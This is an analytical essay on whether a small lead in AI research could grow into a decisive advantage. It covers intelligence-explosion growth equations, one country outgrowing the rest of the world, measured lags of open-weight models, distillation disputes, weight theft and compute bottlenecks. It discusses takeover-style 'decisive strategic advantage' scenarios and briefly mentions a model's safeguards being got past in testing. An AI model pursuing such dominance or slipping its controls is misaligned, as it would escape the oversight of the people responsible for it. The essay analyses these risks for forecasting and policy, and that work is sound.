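Estimates of how fast the cost of using AI is falling conflict. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of completing a given task has fallen about thirteen-fold a year since 2023. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted decline per task, but he grants that his data cannot test their result, since his token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier. Part of the difference comes from method, because Emberson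 and Roodman track the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard while Zhu's main index averages over the market. Method cannot explain all of it, because Zhu's own series for the cheapest capable models fell by 37 or 57 per cent a year per token, depending on the threshold, which is far less than thirteen-fold. The thirteen-fold estimate is more relevant for jobs, but it needs independent confirmation.

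A general fall in prices would let everyone run more copies, but it would not make the weaker model a better substitute, since 71 attempts would still cost 71 times as much as one. Whether it is a good substitute depends on the price gap between weak and strong models at a given time, which can be very large. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens read.

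Chip shortages could make the choice between models more pressing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in early 2026. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. A developer without enough chips must choose between a few copies of its best model and many copies of a cheaper one, but it can reverse that choice in hours.

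## The case that a small research lead can grow

A better AI model may speed up the development of its successor, because it can write code, suggest experiments and check results. By contrast, a better tank did very little to speed up the design of the next one. A developer slightly ahead of its rivals in AI could therefore improve faster than they do and end up far ahead. The gap in quality might then become too wide for greater numbers to offset.

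Cheaper models that trail the frontier would also become less adequate, because a six-month lag could equal several years of progress at today's pace.

### From Good to *AI 2027*

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked as a statistician with Alan Turing's codebreakers during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument explains how a feedback loop could start but not how fast it would run, since each improvement might be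 smaller than the last.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what the loop could do for whoever was ahead. He described a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, and defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a superiority sufficient to "achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds the idea of such an advantage under other names in two influential essays from 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of "decisive economic and military advantage".

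In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of the research organisation Forethought try to estimate how fast an intelligence explosion could be. They consider Bostrom's fast takeoff very unlikely, because chips are limited and training a new model takes about three months, but they still think AI could make years of ordinary progress in months.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a story. In it, AI agents at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automate most of its research in 2027 and make progress ten times as fast. China steals secrets and finished models but, as the AI Futures Project explains, stays three to six months behind through 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible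 for something so detailed. He accepts that each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research improves a technology. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

*A* is the level of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the rate of progress. λ is probably lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as the software gets better and researchers use up the easy ones.

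Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25. If the number of people working stays the same, each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate by 16 per cent. To keep the rate steady, the developer has to expand its research effort by about a third with every doubling.

Now suppose that AI does the research and the developer has a fixed stock of chips. Software twice as good provides twice as much research effort on those chips, so *R* is proportional to *A*:

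growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last as the software improves. If it is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If it is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add that researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and better software does not give them more chips. They therefore multiply λ by α (alpha), the share of research progress that comes from thinking rather than experiments, and the test becomes whether λα/β exceeds 1. Their middle values for λ and β give a ratio of 2.4, but their middle value for α is 0.5, which halves the ratio to 1.2, only narrowly above the threshold. They consider anything from 0.4 to 3.6 possible and think it about 60 per cent likely that progress would accelerate.

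Even with a ratio of 1.2, progress would accelerate rather gently. Each doubling would take only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so the pace would double only after the software had improved a millionfold. Davidson and Houlden also assume that the ratio falls towards zero as software approaches a limit. With all their estimates set to the middle values, the pace peaks about 16 per cent above where it started.

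Most of the speed in their central case comes from an initial jump. They imagine that a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much intellectual labour, but they guess that software would improve only eight times as fast as it does now, with a range from two to 32, because compute and parallel work have limits.

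They assume software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold jump would cut the doubling time to about eleven days. Their middle values then give about 26 doublings in the first year, equal to six and a half years of recent software progress. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to hardware, so this equals a little over three years of overall AI progress. Allowing for their uncertainty about each number, they put the chance of at least three years' progress within one year at about 60 per cent, and of at least ten years' at about 20 per cent.

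OpenAI took roughly three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to reach its reasoning model o3. If a developer's systems already matched its own researchers and it made a jump of that size in a single year, its new systems would be much more capable than those researchers.

### What a four-month lead is worth

When capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

ratio of capabilities = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

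| Capability doubles every | A four-month lead is worth a factor of |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 |
| 6 months | 1.59 |
| 3 months | 2.5 |
| 1 month | 16 |

A follower could therefore make no mistakes, stay exactly four months behind, and still lose ground in capability. This can happen even if λα/β does not exceed 1, because a single large jump in the pace of research is enough to increase the capability gained each month.

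This is why China's small lag matters so much in *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the scenario fits about six years of ordinary progress into eight months, starting when AI can do the coding in AI research. At that pace, a lag of three to six months would equal between two and four and a half years of progress at the recent rate. They put the chance that progress would be faster than in the scenario at roughly 20 per cent.

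The lead can also shrink. Suppose two developers have the same hardware and follow Davidson and Houlden's middle case, but one automates its research four months before the other. When the second developer starts, the first has completed almost twelve doublings and its software is about 3,700 times better. Davidson and Houlden measure software by how many extra copies of an AI would be equally useful, so this does not mean that the model is 3,700 times as clever. Eight months later, the leader is running into the limits of software while the follower is still improving quickly, and the leader's software is only about 26 times better. The largest advantage might therefore last only a few months.

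A follower with more chips could do better. If it can run proportionally more AI researchers and experiments, its growth rate is proportional to the number of chips raised to the power λ. With λ at 0.6, seven times as many chips, roughly the American advantage over China, would make progress about 3.2 times as fast. A developer with that advantage could start four months late and overtake its rival in less than two months. So although the feedback loop can widen a small research lead, it could also favor the side with more chips when the gap in chips is very large.

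### Three feedback loops

AI can contribute to its own improvement in other ways than writing software. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops.

| What AI improves | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Physical industry needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About three months to train a new model | Existing data centres |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chipmakers and toolmakers | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | Existing chip factories |
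| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, using robots | Years to build factories | Almost the whole industrial base |

They expect AI to take over software research first, because it involves no physical work and developers already have the data needed to automate it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another, outside the AI companies. Chip production would come last, since it requires capable robots as well as AI that can do the intellectual work.

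The loops that start later may be more likely to keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating on its own, compared with 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. They put the chance at 90 per cent if all three run together. They stress that these figures, which exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles, are very rough.

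If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both. Any improvement in the robots' design would then make output more than double, unless raw materials became too hard to extract. By contrast, a larger staff of AI software researchers could have fewer and fewer good ideas left to find.

Who benefits would depend on which loop matters. The software loop favours whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms, probably an American company. Progress in chip technology would also give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands some influence. Davidson and colleagues think China and the Gulf states are more likely to play a large part if rapid progress requires all three loops, because they can expand their industry quickly. So even if AI improves AI, better research does not necessarily beat a larger industrial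 base. The production loop resembles the American build-up of the 1940s, except that the factories would also help to build more factories without waiting for new workers.

Progress would still speed up if the software loop failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade simply by doing the work of human researchers in many fields. The loop's failure would weaken the case for a runaway lead in AI software, but a country that used AI researchers early in fields such as materials or weapons could still gain a great deal.

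### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson extends the argument from AI companies to whole economies. He asks whether the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone.

At present, richer economies do not automatically grow faster. If two countries both grow by 3 per cent a year, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Most economists, he acknowledges, do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. He illustrates the possibility with a hyperbolic equation:

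Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Suppose a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the larger economy always grows faster. One bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and initially grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other starts with 40 per cent and initially grows by 2 per cent. After 30 years, the first has 86 per cent of world output. After 33 years it has 98 per cent, although the smaller bloc has nearly tripled its own output. No country could grow this way for long, because its output would become infinite, but the model shows how a modest initial advantage could become overwhelming.

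Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow on its own, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output, which America and its allies already have. He thinks America might reach about 70 per cent alone if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share rose eightfold. A share of 25 per cent cannot rise eightfold, so he presumably means that the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America a 73 per cent share.

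Davidson also considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. America would have to recreate ASML's lithography machines, for example, before it could make its own advanced chips. He imagines a sudden break in which every country's output falls to a third, leaving America's share unchanged. This seems generous to America, because the other countries could keep trading with each other and would probably lose less. A gradual separation would be more plausible, as he says.

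The next objection, which Davidson finds fairly convincing, is that followers can copy. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. In his example, an American AI system instructs German workers on how to build advanced robots in a German factory. American companies would compete for this business, and the robots would end up in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that enrich American companies and citizens.

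He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of America and its allies that extends today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could try the same if China led in AI. Members of any such bloc would have reason to hesitate, because a majority of them could later do the same to the rest.

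A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* goes much further and argues that even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or maybe months. Once AI systems did all the sensitive research, there would be no human employees to leak it and no jobs for human spies to take. But the commenter adds that this requires the rest of the world not to attack the nation or impose a very strong trade embargo. Those conditions would be hard for a small country to meet when everyone else has reason to fear it.

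### What the case assumes

AI has to take over nearly all the research, including the choice of which experiments to run. If people still have to do one slow step, that step will increasingly set the pace. Davidson and Houlden assume there are no such steps, and no pauses for safety checks or legal review. They also assume that extra effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by software efficiency, keeps improving models as much as it has in recent years.

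For a small lead to keep growing, AI software must also have a lot of room left to improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limit on software efficiency is between a million and ten quadrillion times that of the first system to automate AI research. They start from the observation that a person seems to learn with perhaps 10,000 times less computation than such a system would need in training. They then guess how much better than a human brain a learning system could be, which they admit is massively uncertain. If the true limit is much lower, a leader could run out of improvements to make, and its rivals could catch up.

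The advantage also will not last if rivals can copy the improvements about as fast as the leader makes them. When progress is faster, each month of delay puts a follower further behind, but a stolen model is also more valuable.

Mateusz doubts that anyone knows enough about the conditions and limits of self-improvement to base a national strategy on it. He also separates an AI system's ability to destabilise civilisation from its ability to reliably change the world order in its owner's favour, which people who want a race tend to treat as one. A system might have only the first ability, in which case the leader would have built something dangerous without winning. Good included his proviso about a docile machine to exclude roughly this outcome.

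## How long a lead in models lasts

A developer gains little from being ahead if its rivals can copy each new model as soon as it appears. Copying was slow in the 1940s, even for a country that had the better machine. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and Soviet engineers took one apart and reproduced it. Their version, the Tu-4, did not fly until 1947, two years after the war ended, because Soviet factories had to learn to make the parts.

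Copying an AI model can take far less time. A thief with enough chips can run stolen weights the same day, and a laboratory that builds its own model can often match a rival within months.

### How followers catch up

The cheapest way for a follower to catch up is to read published research. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and laboratories everywhere adopted it. A published method saves a follower many failed experiments, but the follower still needs the chips, data and engineering to use it at full scale. Publication can also help the side that is ahead. The Beijing company Moonshot AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Kimi K3*, claims that changes to its architecture and training made its Kimi K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into capability. American companies,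 which have more chips, can use whatever Moonshot publishes.

Rivals also make discoveries independently, and knowing that something works helps them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but kept the training method secret and hid the full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model. Open developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. A follower that rediscovers a method has to run its own experiments, so a shortage of chips slows it down.

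Companies with similar resources can reach similar capabilities at almost the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed large jumps in hacking ability. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, British government testers concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

Employees who change jobs carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run going when chips break. But one person rarely understands the whole system, and what they know goes out of date. Some also take documents. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer, who had secretly been working with Chinese companies, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres. A company that obtained such files would still need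 someone to manufacture the hardware they describe.

An open release gives everyone the finished model, but usually not the training data or the experience needed to build a successor. American companies keep their best models closed, so a Chinese developer cannot reach the frontier by downloading one. Since many of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, American developers may gain as much from open releases as Chinese ones do.

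### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The difference is too small to show that the gap is growing, but it isn't evidence that open models are steadily catching up.

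The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking. Its researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a data analyst with little security training to ones for an expert. They also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. To find the lag, they looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

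AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model it tested, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a real attacker does.

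Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates, and the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one by Mozilla.

| Published | Lag | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | 3 months | General capability |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | 4 months | General capability |
| July 2026, AISI | 4 to 7 months | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks |
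| September 2026, Mozilla | 4 months | Chinese open models against American ones |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | about 7 months | Furniture assembly, from photographs |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | Hacking |

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and American companies make distillation harder. The gap in scores was already wide. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The firm had recently changed its tests, which moved Chinese models slightly further back.

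### Why the figures can mislead

Small differences in score can change a model's measured lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, which is within the uncertainty range, its lag would have been eight months instead of five, because OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150 more than eight months before Kimi K2.6 was released.

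A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is now. The four-month average in May corresponded to a gap of 8 ECI points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another example, using the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Nobody could know in June how long an open model would take to reach 60.

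Benchmarks can make a follower look closer than it is. Its developers may train on problems like those in public tests, and a test on which every good model scores near the maximum cannot separate them. Moonshot also ran Kimi K3's published benchmarks at maximum effort, which Mowshowitz says typically uses many more tokens than similar tests of its American rivals. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent, but percentages can understate a lead even more than months do, because a few points on an easy test may hide a large difference on hard problems.

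Other choices make the gap look larger. AISI did not tune its setup for open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. It also allowed each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. One attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper models, which would help on tasks where repeated attempts can succeed.

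### What Kimi K3 showed

In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the newest American models on key benchmarks. The article called the American lead "gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

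But Amodei was talking about hacking, and the benchmarks that impressed people mostly measured other things. The results below come from The Decoder, Artificial Analysis (2026), and a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The ExploitBench percentage for American models is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

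| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web page coding, rated by people | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 1,668 | 1,760 (Fable 5) |
| Hardest mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Turning software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 32% | 76% |
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 is still dangerous, because it completed an entire simulated network attack once in ten attempts and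 its safeguards did not stop it. The study was preliminary and used only a few tests, but the gap on ExploitBench is too large to be noise.

Kimi K3 therefore did not disprove Amodei's estimate. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a Chinese model would have had to match it at hacking before October to prove him wrong. Epoch tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October and found a lag of six to seven months, at the low end of his range.

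Kimi K3 showed that a Chinese company could come within weeks of American models on some broad measures. Artificial Analysis judged it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted only 49 days from that model's release to Kimi K3's. But Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, and more likely six. He noted that its unofficial ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

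Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3 months before then, but said that its overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gain came from size. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model so far, and Mowshowitz expects it to be a while before Chinese developers can make another jump like that.

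Release dates also made the gap between leader and follower seem to change more than it did. A follower looks closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model, then appears to fall behind until its next release.

### The distillation dispute

American companies say Chinese developers stay close by copying from them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI has made similar accusations, and in April the White House described the practice as "industrial scale". In July Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs, The Decoder reports. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips that export controls should have kept from it.

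Beijing rejected the accusations as baseless and called American threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Tom's Hardware says that several leading Chinese laboratories also deny relying on distillation for their progress.

Both the accusers and the accused have an interest in whether the accusations are believed. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the cheaper Chinese models, are reportedly preparing to go public, and would benefit if Washington restricted those models. They also hold the account records, so outsiders cannot easily check their claims. Moonshot is planning its own share sale, and an admission could bring sanctions. The accusations could still be true, since a company that detects fraudulent accounts has good reason to complain.

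The dates suggest that Fable could have made only a limited contribution to Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 37 days before K3 came out and, as Goujon and colleagues recount, shut off access for all users within days because of an export-control order. That left some time to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly enough to train one with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly explains some of K3's success but nowhere near all of it. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of the success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

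The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. Anthropic's filters block requests for help with advanced attacks, so a rival that trains on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This is plausible, but Kimi K3 was also far behind on the hardest mathematics problems, which Anthropic has no reason to block. A simpler explanation for both results is that Kimi K3 was worse at very hard problems in general.

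Distillation also makes the follower wait for the leader, because the follower can't query a model until it has access to it. Companies can give rivals less to learn from by hiding a model's reasoning and showing only its answers. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with this. Anthropic said in October that it had strengthened its other defences.

### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights would give a follower everything the model can do, including whatever the owner's filters normally block. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 kinds of attack, from breaking into computers to bribing employees, and proposed five levels of security against them. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The researchers thought companies could not yet reach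 the highest level and would probably need government help to do so.

Advice on protecting a model's weights from theft includes keeping them in fewer places, letting fewer people reach them, watching for disloyal insiders and paying outside experts to attempt a theft. Much of this conflicts with wide use. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people needs copies of its model in many data centres, and each copy is another target. Sharing weights with even a select group is risky. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

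Someone who steals a model's weights gets only the current version, without the training data, the records of failed experiments or the staff already working on the next version. A country that relied on theft would have to keep stealing, and each attempt could expose its methods. But the country could also study the stolen model, train it further and use it in its own research, so a single theft might still help after the model was out of date.

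### Withheld models and secrecy

Leads may be longer than they appear in public comparisons, because companies do not have to release their best models. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival matches it four months after the release. The measured lead is four months, but the actual lead is seven. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, which would reduce the true gap, but they have less reason to delay release because a model that is already behind quickly loses its appeal.

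In 2026 the American government also delayed access to some models. Fortune reports that it temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards, and that it initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Such restrictions make distillation harder, but they also lose the developer money and customers. Goujon and colleagues say the sudden loss of Fable 5 made companies and foreign governments more wary of closed models and more drawn to open-weight ones, because nobody can revoke them. Withholding a model is harder to justify once a rival offers something similar, and Fortune says Kimi K3 could push Washington towards looser controls.

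Amodei also wants a longer lead because, he argues, American companies can slow down for safety only by as much as they are ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Evaluations had put Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up. If no lead ever feels safe, no one will feel free to slow down even with a longer one.

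A follower that copies a model still has to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would fill 35 of them, leaving no memory for the computation. If rivals can copy models quickly, the number of chips each side has will matter more.

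## Whether software progress can outrun hardware

Chips may also limit how quickly a developer can improve its models. Researchers test an idea by training small models with and without it, then try the most promising ideas at a larger scale. Every test takes compute. If a developer replaces its researchers with thousands of AI systems but has no more chips for experiments, most of the systems' ideas may have to wait to be tested. The side with the larger industrial base would then lead in quality as well as in numbers.

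Experiments already use most research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90 per cent on experiments. A developer with a fixed stock of chips also has to divide them between running AI researchers and running those researchers' experiments.

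### Labour and compute

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. A common one is

Y = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is research output, *K* is compute for experiments, and *L* is research labour by people or AI systems. The weight γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits output however much labour there is. If it is exactly 1, the equation becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), and more labour can again raise output without limit.

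Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and labour then rises tenfold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, both inner exponents are −1, so output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
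| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

An elasticity slightly below 1 makes little difference at first, because the ceiling is far away. Davidson and Houlden guess that 900 times the intellectual labour would improve software eight times as fast, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8 in this example. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase in labour would not quite double the pace.

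Equal weights probably overstate how much adding labour raises output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, and a firm that spends well pays for each input roughly in proportion to its contribution. With a labour weight of one third and an elasticity of 1, ten times the labour gives only 2.2 times the output.

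There are plausible arguments for both high and low elasticities. More labour lets a developer design experiments carefully, discard bad ideas before testing them, and learn more from small tests. But developers eventually have to test ideas in a large model, which takes a lot of compute however clever the researchers are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the condition for runaway software progress depends on the elasticity. If it is above 1, the condition is the same as in the growth equation: extra research effort must help more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas hurts. If it is below 1, progress can run away only if ideas get *easier* to find as the field advances. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

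### Estimating the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of four developers: OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024, and the four firms used more of it per employee. Compute and labour are good substitutes if compute per employee rises by more than 1 per cent each time wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated a rise of about 2.6 per cent, using 27 observations that each cover one firm in one year.

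They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models. Frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing was getting cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

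| Data used | Elasticity if total compute matters | Elasticity if near-frontier experiments matter |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say that their checks gave qualitatively similar results. That is a generous description of the 0.89 estimate, which is below the threshold of 1 in their own theory. The margins of error around 0.89 and 1.49 both include 1, so even the more optimistic assumption does not reliably show that compute and labour are substitutes.

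The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second set of estimates badly wrong. The estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's compute implies a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one instead of one to three. An error of the same size in every year would leave the elasticity unchanged, but a change in the true ratio over time would distort it. The headcounts include people in operations and product jobs, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources.

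Better records from the same years would be of limited help, because no developer had a thousand times the usual research labour but only the usual number of chips. An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get, using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

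### How fast software improves

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, have collected estimates of its speed.

| What became more efficient | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Initial training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Initial training at small scale | 1.5-fold |
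| Initial training at frontier scale | 2.5-fold |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold |
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold |

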